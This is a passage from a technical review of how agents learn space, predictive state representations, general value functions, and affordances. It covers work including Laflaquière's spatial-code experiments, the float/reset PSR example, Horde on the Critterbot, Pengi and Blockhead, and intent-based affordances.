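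The network's predictions in the room were far from perfect, yet the codes in MME still matched the layout of space. The results also held with 25 numbers per code and with six-motor bodies. This makes it less likely that the spatial structure depended on a lucky choice of network or body.

### What the agent recovers, and what it takes for granted

The network recovers the topology of the sensor's positions (which positions are neighbours) and their distances up to an affine map. An affine map keeps straight lines straight and equal steps in the same direction equal, but it can stretch one direction more than another. A code that doubled all left-right distances would still have a $D_{metric}$ of 0. The agent can therefore compare the lengths of two steps to the right, but not necessarily those of a step to the right and a step forward. Comparing lengths across directions would require rotations,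 which these experiments don't include.

The agent also depends on several conditions that the designers arranged:

- Its base stays fixed, so each motor state always puts the sensor in the same place relative to the base.
- It can read its motor states exactly.
- The environment moves rigidly, as a whole, and stays still long enough for the agent to move.
- No two sensor positions look alike in every environment.

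The requirement that the whole environment move as one is the least realistic, since real objects usually move one at a time. If the agent follows one moving object with its eye, everything else in view shifts. Laflaquière and colleagues suggest that the agent could look for compensable changes in only part of its sensory input. They also expect more complex bodies to cause trouble. An agent with two arms, for example, could compensate for an object's movement only by moving both arms rigidly together, which it would rarely do by chance.

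Another solution is to let the agent move its own base. A hop to the left changes the sensor's input in the same way as shifting the whole room to the right, so the room can stay still. This equivalence also makes it hard for an agent to tell its own motion from the world's. In *Emergence of Spatial Coordinates via Exploration*, Laflaquière (2020) placed an arm with a camera on a base that hops to random places in ten different rooms. The arm had four motors, one of which was a dummy that had no effect on it. The network trained on 10,000 transitions from each room. When the agent hopped between transitions, the codes matched the camera's positions well and were unaffected by the dummy motor. When it never hopped, the codes had the right neighbours but irregular distances. When it hopped in the middle of each transition, both the neighbours and the distances were wrong. The three conditions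 ranked in the same order as MME, MM and MEM.

The hopping agent still has to adopt the same postures wherever it stands, and its camera keeps the same orientation relative to the base. It also never learns where its base is in the room, because its agent-centred codes give only the camera's position relative to the body.

Rotation has received less attention, although *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2018) includes it. In that study, a simulated robotic arm with a retina at its tip learned a set of codes shaped like a plane combined with a circle. The plane corresponds to the retina's position and the circle to its orientation, which returns to its starting point after a full turn. Rotation is harder to combine with the averaging of step lengths, because movements that compensate for the same rotation are not equally long. The eye has to travel further to compensate when an object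 turns about a distant point than when it turns about a near one.

A group at Sorbonne University that includes Marcel, Godon, Argentieri and Gas studies the structure of the actions themselves, without first measuring distances. They aim for results that don't depend on how a particular agent encodes its signals. They propose that if an agent can predict how each action changes its readings, the way these predictions combine reveals how the actions combine. For example, three left turns change the readings of Pak's robot with four light sensors in the same way as one right turn, so the robot can infer that the two are equivalent. The approach works only for actions whose results the agent can predict.

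### Is space an invention of the agent?

Terekhov and O'Regan go beyond the claim that an agent can learn about space. They argue that the space we perceive could be a construct that simplifies our sensorimotor data, and that there may be no physical space.

Their main evidence is an imaginary agent that lives in a world of sound. It can't move, but it has a single hair cell that vibrates most strongly when a note matches the cell's natural frequency, which the agent can change by stiffening the cell. When a note changes pitch, the agent can retune the cell to get its earlier sensation back. It therefore learns the same kind of functions as the agent on the rail, and the functions it learns from single notes also work for chords. For this agent, a chord in a higher key is the same object in another place, and a piece of music is like a silent film in which objects appear, move and vanish.

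The example shows that an agent can't tell from its sensorimotor data alone whether the dimension it has found is physical space. But the agent hasn't made the dimension up, because pitches have an order and chords keep their structure when a pianist transposes them. If they didn't, the agent would find no functions that carry over from one chord to another. Terekhov and O'Regan's conditions require changes that apply to every environment and combine with one another consistently, so an agent that meets them has discovered something about its world, even if it would be wrong to call it space.

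The argument leaves open the possibility that physical space does not exist, but does not establish it. In the simulations, the agents recover Euclidean geometry because the programmers used Euclidean geometry to calculate what the sensors receive.

The agent's division between spatial changes and other changes is better described as an invention, because it depends on what the agent can do. Terekhov and O'Regan's tray-shaped agent can slide its retina but not turn it, so it counts position as spatial but not orientation. An agent that controls its pupils also counts brightness as spatial. Laflaquière and colleagues point out that an arm confined to a plane would treat an object moving towards or away from that plane as changing in nature rather than position. They consider this adequate for such an agent, because it can't act in the missing direction. It is adequate for choosing where to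 move the arm, but an object from outside the plane can still hit the arm.

These results also don't show how people come to perceive space. Laflaquière and colleagues think evolution has probably given us some built-in knowledge of space, which would make learning faster. Their work shows only that an agent could learn about space with less built-in knowledge.

Later work has extended the approach, mostly through small studies of separate problems. Marcel, Argentieri and Gas have applied it to touch. Laflaquière has studied how a naive agent could learn to perceive objects and how it could discover that it has a visual field. The visual-field study concerns convolution, which applies the same feature detector at every position in an image. Laflaquière argues that an agent could learn this structure from its own movements, so designers may not need to build it into image-processing networks.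 Other researchers do build structure in. *Action of the Euclidean versus projective group on an agent’s internal space* (2025), for instance, gives an agent's world model a chosen set of geometric transformations and examines how the agent then explores. Symmetry-based representation learning instead trains networks to find codes that transform in step with the agent's actions.

The 2019 and 2020 networks learned in simulation from random postures, with cameras that moved only within a plane. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz name two next steps: movement with all three translations and all three rotations, and an allocentric description that includes the positions of other objects. The second is harder because these agents rely on a fixed link between posture and sensor position to learn, and no such link exists between an agent's posture and its place in a room.

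## Using predictions of experience as the agent's state

An agent that can't tell where it is in a room from its joint positions needs some other record of its situation. A POMDP agent keeps a belief about hidden states. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) proposed a record made up entirely of predictions of what the agent would observe if it took particular actions.

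When the rail agent can't read the length of its arm, Maye and Engel's model uses the previous reading to tell whether a reading of 50 comes from just short of the lamp or just past it. The agent could instead store the probability of reading 100 if it extended its arm by one more unit. That probability is 1 when the arm is just short of the lamp and 0 when it is just past it, so it distinguishes the two positions as the remembered reading does.

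### Tests and core tests

A test is a sequence of actions and observations, $t = a^1o^1 \cdots a^ko^k$. It succeeds if the agent takes those actions and gets those observations in that order. A history $h$ is a sequence of the same kind that has already happened. The probability of a test given a history is

$$p(t \mid h) = \Pr(o^1 \cdots o^k \mid h,\, a^1 \cdots a^k) = \frac{p(ht)}{p(h)}$$

where $ht$ is the history followed by the test.

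Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, arrange these probabilities in a system-dynamics matrix, with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible test. They treat this infinite matrix as the system itself, not a model of it, because it contains the result of every experiment an agent could do. Maye and Engel's counts are estimates of the columns for one-step tests.

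Many of the columns are usually redundant. The rank of the matrix is the largest number of columns of which none is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank is $k$, we can pick $k$ such columns and call their tests the core tests, $Q$. Every other test $t$ then has a fixed list of weights $m_t$ that gives its probability after any history:

$$p(t \mid h) = p(Q \mid h)^{\top} m_t$$

The agent can therefore forget the history and keep only the $k$ numbers in $p(Q \mid h)$, which form a linear predictive state representation (PSR). "Linear" describes how the test probabilities relate to one another. The system itself can have nonlinear dynamics, as *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations* (2013) points out.

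After action $a$ and observation $o$, the agent updates its prediction for each core test $q_i$:

$$p(q_i \mid hao) = \frac{p(aoq_i \mid h)}{p(ao \mid h)} = \frac{p(Q \mid h)^{\top} m_{aoq_i}}{p(Q \mid h)^{\top} m_{ao}}$$

The numerator is the old probability of getting $o$ and then passing the test, and the denominator is the old probability of getting $o$. The agent computes both from the $k$ stored numbers.

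### The float/reset problem

Littman and colleagues illustrate the method with five hidden states in a row. The float action, $f$, moves the system one state left or right with equal probability, or leaves it in place if the move would go past the end. The reset action, $r$, moves it to the far right. The agent observes 1 if it resets when the system is already at the far right, and 0 otherwise.

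The test $r1$ means "reset and observe 1", so its probability is the probability that the system is at the far right. Just after a reset this is 1. One float spreads the belief over the five states to (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), and a second float to (0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5), so the probability is 0.5 both times. It then drops after every second float and approaches 0.2, where all five states are equally likely. A linear PSR for this system needs five core tests:

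| Floats since reset | $r1$ | $f0r1$ | $f0f0r1$ | $f0f0f0r1$ | $f0f0f0f0r1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.273 |

When the agent floats, each prediction moves one place to the left, and only the last one needs calculating. If $x_1$ to $x_5$ are the old predictions, the new last one is

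$$x_5' = 0.0625\,x_1 - 0.0625\,x_2 - 0.75\,x_3 + 0.75\,x_4 + x_5$$

From the top row, this gives $0.0625 - 0.03125 - 0.375 + 0.28125 + 0.375 = 0.3125$. When the agent resets, it goes back to the top row, whatever it observes.

An agent that remembers only a fixed number of past steps can't make these predictions exactly. Suppose it remembers three steps. Its memory contains three floats whether the reset was followed by three floats or five, but the probability of $r1$ is 0.375 in the first case and 0.3125 in the second. An agent that remembers $k$ steps has the same problem, because it can't distinguish $k$ floats after a reset from $k+2$.

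The error is small in this example because the probability is below 0.206 after 20 floats, so a 20-step window can always stay within 0.006 of the correct value. A window does much worse when an early event stays important, for example when a sign at the start of a long corridor shows which way to turn at the end.

### Why $n$ hidden states need at most $n$ tests

Littman and colleagues proved that if a POMDP with $n$ hidden states can describe a system, so can a linear PSR with at most $n$ tests. For each test $t$, let $u(t)$ list the probabilities that it succeeds from each hidden state. In float/reset, $u(r1)$ is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and $u(f0r1)$ is (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). If $b(h)$ is the belief after history $h$, then

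$$p(t \mid h) = b(h)^{\top} u(t)$$

Each list has $n$ entries, so at most $n$ of the lists can be linearly independent, and every other list is a weighted sum of those. The belief enters the formula in the same way for every test, so applying the same weights to the probabilities of the independent tests gives the probability of any other test after any history.

The reverse is not true. Singh and colleagues cite a system of rank 3, found by Herbert Jaeger, that no POMDP with finitely many hidden states can describe. A POMDP updates its belief using probabilities, which can't be negative, but a PSR can use negative weights, as the float formula does.

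Jaeger's observable operator models, which he introduced in 1997, are closely related to predictive state representations (PSRs). They update a state vector with one matrix, or operator, for each observation. Singh and colleagues proved that the two are equally powerful for a system that the agent only watches. When the agent also acts, the version of Jaeger's model whose state consists of predictions is less powerful than a PSR, because all its predictions must be about the same sequence of actions. For example, suppose an agent can be in one of three situations. Action $a$ can't distinguish the second from the third, and action $b$ can't distinguish the first from the third. The agent then needs predictions about both actions to tell all three apart.

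Some systems need far fewer tests if the update can be nonlinear. In float/reset, the first two columns of the table are enough, because no pair of values repeats as the floats continue. Singh and colleagues also describe a register of $k$ bits that the agent can rotate, with only one bit visible. A POMDP needs $2^k$ states to represent it, while a nonlinear PSR needs $k+1$ tests. For ten bits, that is 1,024 states compared with 11 tests. However, the agent would also have to find the nonlinear update rule, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

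### The same information in other coordinates?

The proof shows how a predictive state relates to a belief. If $U$ is the matrix with the core tests' lists as its columns, then $p(Q \mid h)^{\top} = b(h)^{\top}U$. With $n$ core tests, $U$ has an inverse, so the belief can also be calculated from the predictions. After two floats, for example, the belief (0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and the predictions (0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0.3125, 0.3125) carry the same information. *Predictive State Temporal Difference Learning* (2010) notes that any invertible mixture of the predictions would work equally well.

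A predictive state differs from a world state when the world state includes something that no experiment can reveal. For example, if the rail agent can move only its arm, its predictive state is the same when its base is at 4 and the lamp is at 7 as when its base is at 9 and the lamp is at 12. If the agent can also roll to the end of the rail and feel the bump, its predictive state must differ between the two arrangements, because it has to roll a different distance in each. The agent's pose therefore matters to a predictive state only if it affects what the agent could experience.

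Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* that even unlimited data may not determine the hidden states. They construct two three-state variants of float/reset. In one, the float action returns the system to the reset state with probability 0.5 from the second state and 0 from the third. In the other, these probabilities are 0 and 0.475. No sequence of actions can distinguish the two systems, so an agent can predict its observations equally well without determining which is correct.

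An agent that uses predictions as its state may be at a disadvantage when it is given a goal. Shaw and colleagues had a planner steer a system to the middle of a noisy hallway. When they rewarded the observations typical of the middle, the planner couldn't distinguish being there from being uncertain of its position, since both produced the same mix of observations, and it kept resetting unnecessarily. When they rewarded the hidden state instead, it behaved correctly once it had enough data. They take this as a reason to recover an explicit POMDP. But the predictive state wasn't missing any information, because the probability of being in the middle is a weighted sum of test predictions, and their method works by estimating the weights.

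According to *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021), an ordinary PSR can misrepresent a POMDP's rewards, so the best policy under the PSR may differ from the best policy in the POMDP. This can happen when the reward depends on a difference that never shows up in the observations. Having the PSR predict rewards as well as observations fixes the problem.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks whether a successful agent needs a predictive state. The agent bets on whether a test will succeed. Suppose the probability of success is 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another, but the agent's memory is the same after both. Whatever it bets, it will win half the time on average, whereas an agent that remembered the difference would win 80% of the time. An agent that does well on such bets must therefore distinguish the two histories in its memory. Unlike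 the theorem that general agents contain world models, this result covers agents that can't observe the full state.

The result applies only to differences that the bets depend on. Simple bets also don't show that the agent has the exact probabilities, because probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same choice. To recover the exact values, Nayebi has the agent choose between the test and lotteries with different chances of winning, and looks for the chance at which the agent switches.

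For a finite POMDP without redundant states, a predictive state is the belief state expressed in different coordinates. It is still an alternative way to build an agent, because the designer doesn't have to specify the hidden states and the agent can check a prediction by acting on it.

### General value functions and the Horde experiments

A test specifies every action and observation, but many useful questions are less specific, such as how long a robot can drive forward before it hits something. Sutton and Tanner (2004) took a step towards such questions with temporal-difference networks, in which predictions can be about other predictions. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, then used general value functions. A conventional value function predicts an agent's total future reward. A general value function predicts the total of any signal, and it has four parts:

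- a policy $\pi$, which is the way of behaving that the question asks about;
- a signal $r$, which the agent adds up at each step;
- a termination function $\gamma$, where $1-\gamma(s)$ is the probability that the question ends when the agent reaches state $s$;
- a final amount $z$, which the agent adds at the end.

If the question ends at time $T$, the answer for state $s$ and action $a$ is

$$q(s,a;\pi,\gamma,r,z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r(S_k) + z(S_T)\;\middle|\; S_t=s,\,A_t=a,\,\pi,\,\gamma\right]$$

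To predict the time to an obstacle, the researchers let $\pi$ be "always drive forward" and set $r=1$ and $z=0$. They set $\gamma$ to 0 when the front infrared sensor exceeds a threshold and to 1 otherwise. The sum then counts the steps until the robot is close to an obstacle. Each step lasted about 30 milliseconds, so a prediction of 40 would mean about 1.2 seconds.

Horde is a collection of small learners, called demons, that each learn the answer to one question. It ran on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot with many sensors. All the demons learn from the same stream of experience, even while the robot follows a different policy from the one a demon's question is about. A demon whose question is about driving forward can learn from any short stretch in which the robot does so.

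The time-to-obstacle demon learned to predict accurately in all three ranges of sensor readings that the researchers checked. Another demon predicted how long a spinning wheel would take to stop, and adjusted its prediction when they moved the robot from carpet into the air and then onto a wooden floor.

Eight other demons each learned a policy for maximising a different sensor reading while the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps, and all ended up close to the best possible performance. Learning one such policy by practising it took about 25,000 steps, so learning all eight in turn would have taken about twice as long. In a last experiment, a demon learned from 8.5 hours of random driving to turn the robot towards a bright light and drive to it.

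These results are good evidence that a robot can learn many predictions at once from ordinary experience. The researchers ran thousands of demons in real time on laptops. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) report in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* that an earlier system also learned thousands of predictions, but about only one policy at a time.

However, Horde doesn't show that predictions can serve as an agent's state, because its demons compute their answers from current sensor readings and sometimes the last action. The time-to-obstacle demon's only input was which of 26 ranges the front sensor's reading fell in, so it would make the same prediction for two obstacles at different distances if they gave the same reading. Sutton and colleagues also say they only suggest how a robot could use what the demons learn.

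### Finding the right questions

The researchers chose all of Horde's questions themselves. In *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations*, Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon (2009) distinguish the discovery problem of finding a set of core tests from the learning problem of estimating their weights.

Littman and colleagues give a search procedure for finding the tests. It starts with the empty test and adds one action-observation pair at a time to the front, keeping each new test whose list $u(t)$ is independent of the lists for the tests already kept. In float/reset, it finds $f0$, $r0$, $f0r0$, $f0f0r0$ and $f0f0f0r0$ and then stops. But the procedure calculates the lists from a POMDP, so it needs the model that the tests are supposed to replace.

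Finding tests from experience alone is much harder. The number of possible tests grows with their length as quickly as the number of histories does. To estimate a test's probability after a particular history, the agent also has to experience that history many times. With limited data, random errors make almost every column of the matrix look independent, so a program has to distinguish real differences from errors.

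*Learning Predictive State Representations* (Singh, Littman and colleagues) introduced the first algorithm for learning PSRs. *Learning and Discovery of Predictive State Representations in Dynamical Systems with Reset* (James and Singh, 2004) introduced one that could also discover the tests, but only if the agent had an action that returned the system to its starting point. James and Singh had to add such an action to the standard benchmark problems, and a robot in a building usually has none.

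Later methods avoid choosing core tests. Shaw and colleagues count how often each sequence occurs in one long random run and put the estimated probabilities in a large matrix of histories and tests. A singular value decomposition finds the few directions in which the matrix varies most. The number of large singular values indicates how many numbers the state needs, though someone still has to set the threshold for "large". But each number in the state is a mixture of many predictions, so the agent can't check it with a single experiment.

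Their results support the idea that predictions are easier to learn than hidden states. They compared their method with expectation-maximisation, a standard way of fitting a POMDP to data. Expectation-maximisation produced models that predicted observations correctly but had the wrong hidden dynamics. But the test problems had only a few states.

Recent methods for larger problems learn features with neural networks instead of selecting tests. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives features from a decomposition of the system's dynamics and evaluates them on more than 20 simulated control tasks. With camera images as input, these methods matched or outperformed leading model-based methods without generating imagined trajectories. This is evidence that a learned state can support control, but a person could not read its features as questions.

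An agent can also learn which general value functions to use. In meta-gradient learning, it adjusts its questions based on how much learning to answer them helps with its main task. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) applies this technique to trading. With this technique, people don't have to write every question by hand, but questions selected for one reward may be of little use for another.

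### A world bigger than the agent

The $n$-tests theorem is less reassuring when $n$ is enormous. Javed and Sutton (2024) proposed the big world hypothesis, that the world is orders of magnitude larger than any agent in it. If so, an agent cannot store a full belief or a full set of core tests. It must use an approximate state, which leaves out so much that even a world with fixed laws will seem to keep changing. Rafiee and Sutton see this as a link with enactive views of perception, in which continual interaction is also necessary.

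Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, formalize the idea by making the agent part of its environment. The environment can carry out any computation, as Conway's Game of Life can, and the agent is a program that occupies a finite part of it. They prove that such an agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many states, so the theorem gives no finite limit on the number of tests.

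They also propose a measure called interactivity, which is high when an agent's behaviour becomes more complex but remains predictable from its past. By this measure, an agent that stops learning is never optimal. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks did better as they grew. But the experiments measure interactivity by how much continued learning reduces prediction error compared with a copy that has stopped learning. An agent that stops learning would therefore be expected to score badly, but it wouldn't necessarily do worse at an ordinary task such as finding a charging socket.

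Under the hypothesis, general value functions are preferable to a complete PSR because an agent can learn a limited set of useful predictions and keep correcting them, as the stopping-time demon did on each new floor. A POMDP model can also be approximate, so this advantage doesn't rule out hidden states.

### Does reinforcement learning already meet the enactive standard?

Rafiee and Sutton argue that reinforcement learning resembles enactive views in its structure but is not equivalent to them. They compare the two on four points:

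| Enactive idea | What reinforcement learning has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | The agent gathers its own data by acting | Experience as a bodily skill that matters to the agent |
| Inseparability of action and perception | Action is central to learning | Perception usually still comes before action |
| Autonomy | The agent judges its behaviour by the long-term consequences | The standard of success comes from outside, as a reward function |
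| Embodiment | Some agents learn in robot bodies | The body is a detail of implementation and not a condition for cognition |

The second point depends on what "inseparable" means. In a PSR, every number in the state is a prediction of what would follow from an action, so perception and action are inseparable in content. But the program still updates its state before choosing an action, as usual. Rafiee and Sutton ask what would count as a higher degree of inseparability, and until someone answers that, it is hard to say how far a PSR falls short.

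The enactive theorists' point about autonomy is more convincing. One of Horde's eight demons learned to maximise the signal from the charging station's beacon because the researchers had made that signal its reward, and it would have learned the same thing with a full battery. An animal, by contrast, needs food to survive, and on the enactive view its standards of success and failure come from that need. Meta-gradient learning doesn't give an agent standards of its own, because the agent chooses its own questions but still judges them by a reward that someone else has set.

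The evidence on embodiment is mixed. The stopping-time demon's prediction depended on the robot's wheels and the floor, so the body shaped what the robot learned. But the same algorithm would run on any stream of signals, including share prices. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether a software agent with tools could count as embodied.

Rafiee and Sutton also say that large language models can't evaluate their own outputs without an external signal, because they learn by imitating human text. That description is incomplete, since developers now also train them by reinforcement learning. This brings the models closer to other reinforcement learners by Rafiee and Sutton's criteria, although the standard of success still comes from outside the models.

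## Learning which actions a situation allows

One of Horde's demons predicted how long a robot could drive forward before it came close to an obstacle. If the predicted time is long enough, the robot can drive forward. An agent that makes such a prediction for each of its actions can describe its situation by what it can do there. The psychologist James Gibson proposed in the 1970s that animals perceive their surroundings in this way, and he called the possibilities for action *affordances*.

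### Where affordances are

Water allows swimming for a fish but not for a land animal, as Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) note in *What can I do here?* Similarly, a seat can be anything at a suitable height to sit on, whatever its shape or colour. An agent that recognised seats by this test could use chairs unlike any it had seen.

Gibson's readers disagree about whether affordances belong to the environment or to the relation between environment and animal. *Ecological Psychology and Enactivism* (Read and Szokolszky, 2020) reports enactive theorists' objection that Gibson's affordances exist before anyone has experienced them and so are not truly relational. Rafiee and Sutton say that affordances emerge through interaction and are not fixed properties of the environment. Read and Szokolszky, who follow Gibson, reply that he never described ready-made properties that an animal merely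 responds to, because his theory is about how organism and environment fit each other.

In the rail example, both sides are partly right. Suppose an agent's base is at position 4 and its arm extends up to 4 units, so it can bring its sensor to any lamp between 4 and 8. An agent with the same base position but a 2-unit arm can reach only as far as 6. A lamp at 7 affords reaching to the first agent but not the second, so the affordance isn't a property of the lamp alone. But the first agent could reach the lamp even if it had never moved its arm. An affordance can therefore depend on an agent's body without depending on its experience, which the agent needs only to discover the affordance.

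Read and Szokolszky disagree more deeply with the idea of sensorimotor contingencies, because they deny that perception is built from sensations. They argue that a theory that starts from meaningless sensations, as a naive agent does, can't explain where meaning comes from. In Gibson's theory, animals detect information about their surroundings directly. Programs that compute affordances from signals or states therefore use Gibson's idea of affordances without following his theory of perception.

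Drayson, in *What is action-oriented perception?*, also distinguishes three senses of "perceiving an affordance": seeing that an action is possible, seeing the situation as inviting it, and seeing the situation as demanding it. For a program, only the first and weakest sense separates perceiving affordances from choosing an action, since an agent that perceived which action its situation demanded would have nothing left to decide.

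### Naming things by their role

In *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) proposed *deictic representation*, which picks things out by their relation to the agent and their role in what it is doing. Most programs of the 1980s instead gave each object a name, such as CUP-37. "The cup I am drinking from" may refer to different cups on different days. An agent that knows what to do when the cup it is drinking from is empty can apply that knowledge to each of them without a general rule about cups. Agre considered the idea closely related to Gibson's affordances.

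Agre and David Chapman built a program called Pengi to test the idea on a video game. The player controls a penguin in a maze of ice cubes and has to kill bees by kicking cubes at them, while the bees try to sting the penguin or kick cubes at it. A conventional program would keep a model of the board with names for every bee and cube. Pengi keeps track of things like "the bee I am attacking", so it treats two bees the same way if they play the same part in the game.

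Pengi has a visual system and a central system. The visual system can place a few markers on objects and perform operations such as finding the first thing in a given direction. The central system is a circuit of logic gates with no memory. At each moment, it selects an action based on facts about the marked objects, such as whether the bee is running away.

This is enough for behaviour that looks planned. If no cube is in line with a bee, Pengi can kick one cube so that it slides into another and stops in line with the bee. It then moves behind the first cube and kicks it again. It makes the second kick because it sees a cube, a clear path and a bee in a row, not because it has stored a two-step plan, and it would do the same if another player had put the cube there. If the bee flies off after the first kick, Pengi does something else. Agre reported that Pengi played slightly better than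 he did and won from time to time.

Agre and Chapman (1987) said in *Pengi* that their program needed no explicit models of the world. That is true of its central system, but the markers are a form of memory, as Chapman (1989) pointed out in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. Pengi also always sees the whole board. Agre conceded that there is no sharp line between simulating the future and tracing a cube's path across the visible board. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) contested the broader claim that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity. Pengi is weak evidence for that claim, because its designers had studied the game and built in the tactics a planner would have had to work out.

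Chapman's program Blockhead, which copies any stack of blocks it is shown, illustrates how much a deictic description can leave out. Chapman wrote it in a day after a critic argued that systems like Pengi could not stack lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", because the number of arrangements grows too fast. With 45 blocks there are about $10^{56}$ arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them with a central system of 152 gates. When it has to dig out a block, it puts all the blocks on top of it on the table, so it doesn't matter which blocks they are.

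Describing things by role can cause problems when one thing has two roles. Agre once used his coffee mug to hold down a newspaper in a breeze, then picked it up to take a sip, and the paper began to blow away. "The cup I am drinking from" and "the weight on my newspaper" were the same object, but neither description includes that information, which an agent that named its objects would have had.

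### A learner that chooses where to look

Agre and Chapman wrote all of Pengi's rules by hand, and Chapman thought one of the best criticisms of it was that it didn't improve with practice. Whitehead and Ballard tried to have an agent learn such rules. The agent had to pick up a green block, which might have other blocks on top of it. It had two markers, one for handling blocks and one only for looking. It received 20 bits of input, mostly the colour, shape and stack height of the two marked objects. Eight of its 14 actions moved blocks or the handling marker, and the other six moved the looking marker.

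What the agent senses depends on where its markers are. If the looking marker is on the green block, the input includes how many blocks cover it, so the agent can tell how far it is from success. If the marker is on a blue block, the input could come from many piles. The agent therefore has to learn where to look as well as what to do. Each task depends on the other, because the agent can't tell which views are useful until it knows how to solve the problem.

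Whitehead and Ballard's solution uses the errors that ambiguous views cause. As in their row of eight states, a value learned for two merged situations is too high for one of them. A view that always corresponds to the same value need not produce such errors. Before each action on the world, their algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. The agent moves its looking marker four times, which gives it up to five views of the same scene.
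2. It normally picks the action with the highest value in any of these views.
3. After acting, it compares that value with the reward it received plus the discounted value of the new situation.
4. If the old value was too high, the agent resets it to zero, because the view may be ambiguous. Otherwise it updates the value by ordinary Q-learning.
5. It adjusts the values for the same action in the other views more slowly.

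The agent practised on 1,000 random piles of four blocks and gave up on a pile after 30 steps. It failed on nearly every pile at first but on fewer than 5% by the end. It learned to solve the easy piles first and built on those solutions to solve the harder ones, though it still failed on about a tenth of the piles with three blocks on top of the green one. The results were similar when Whitehead and Ballard added up to 20 irrelevant blocks.

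The algorithm requires a deterministic world. If the reward for the same action varies, the agent will sometimes overestimate it even from an unambiguous view, and will then discard that view. At least one view must also contain the information the agent needs. Whitehead and Ballard say that their learner could not solve the fruitcake problem, because a few markers can't show that every letter is in place. Blockhead solves it because its designer decided in advance what each marker should track.

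### When the smaller description was harder to learn from

*The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (Finney, Gardiol and Oates, 2013), a study that dates from 2002, compared two deictic agents with one that received a full description of the blocks, giving each one's name, colour and position. Whitehead and Ballard had used the same kind of task but had not made this comparison. Each deictic agent had a movable focus and one extra marker. The "focused" agent received details only of the block in focus, while the "wide" agent received details of both marked blocks. The researchers used general-purpose features and actions instead of choosing them to suit the task.

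They tried two arrangements of blocks, the second with one more distracting block. The figures for observations are the sizes of lookup tables, including combinations that can't occur:

| | Full description | Focused deictic | Wide deictic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying states, first arrangement | 5,760 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Underlying states, second arrangement | 172,800 | 8,640 | 8,640 |
| Possible observations, first arrangement | about 10 billion | 512 | 4,096 |
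| Possible observations, second arrangement | about 3 trillion | 512 | 4,096 |
| Actions | 5, then 6 | 12 | 12 |

When all the agents used neural networks to estimate values, the deictic ones had no advantage in the first arrangement and did worse in the second, although they should have had a large advantage in both, especially the second. With a method that grows a decision tree, the deictic agents learned faster at first but never did as well as the fully informed agent had done with a neural network.

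The table indicates part of the reason. In the second arrangement, 8,640 states share at most 512 observations, so each of the focused agent's observations corresponds to an average of about 17 or more states. The description is small because it merges states, and many of the merged states require different actions. For instance, an agent looking at a red block can't tell whether it should pick the block up to uncover the green one or keep looking for the green one.

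The researchers gave the agents a short history to make up for this, but it didn't always help. If the agent has just looked up from the green block, the red block it sees must be on top of the green one, but after looking at the table and then jumping to "something red", the agent can't tell from its history which red block it has found. Random exploration makes this worse because it moves the focus, and the agent loses track of where it is looking. Finney and colleagues conclude that this creates a vicious circle, because the agent needs to tell states apart to learn a good policy, but its history is informative only once it has a good policy.

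They tested this explanation by changing the actions. "Pick up" now took the top block of whichever stack the agent was looking at, and the agent could no longer swap its focus with its marker, so losing its place mattered less. The deictic agents learned as fast as the fully informed agent in the first arrangement and slightly faster in the second, although neither kind generally found the best policy.

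These results are compatible with Whitehead and Ballard's. Their agent could sense the height of a stack and jump to its top in one action, so looking at the green block gave it the information it needed. Finney and colleagues' agents could see only which markers were next to a block, and had to climb the stack one block at a time. An agent-centred description helped when someone had chosen features that suited the task, but the learner could not compensate for unsuitable ones. Finney and colleagues suggest learning a model of the hidden state or using descriptions based on relations between objects.

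### Affordances as intended results

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that every action is available in every state. Khetarpal and colleagues drop this assumption, and define success by an *intent*: for each action $a$ and state $s$, a probability distribution $I_a(s)$ over the states that the action should lead to. An action is afforded in a state if its real results are close enough to the intended ones. If $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ is the real distribution over next states, the affordances are the pairs that satisfy

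$$d\big(I_a(s),\,P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \epsilon, \qquad d(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x}|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The distance $d$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never give the same result. Suppose the intent of "left" is to arrive one square to the left. The move works 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in place, so the distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2+0.2)=0.2$. The move always fails next to the left wall, so the distance there is 1. "Left" is therefore afforded everywhere except next to that wall if $\epsilon=0.25$, and nowhere if $\epsilon=0.1$.

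An intent is separate from a reward, so a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone who is about to go to bed. This separation matches the weakest of Drayson's readings and lets an agent reuse its affordances when its goals change. An affordance in this sense is a prediction about one action, so an agent could also learn it as a general value function.

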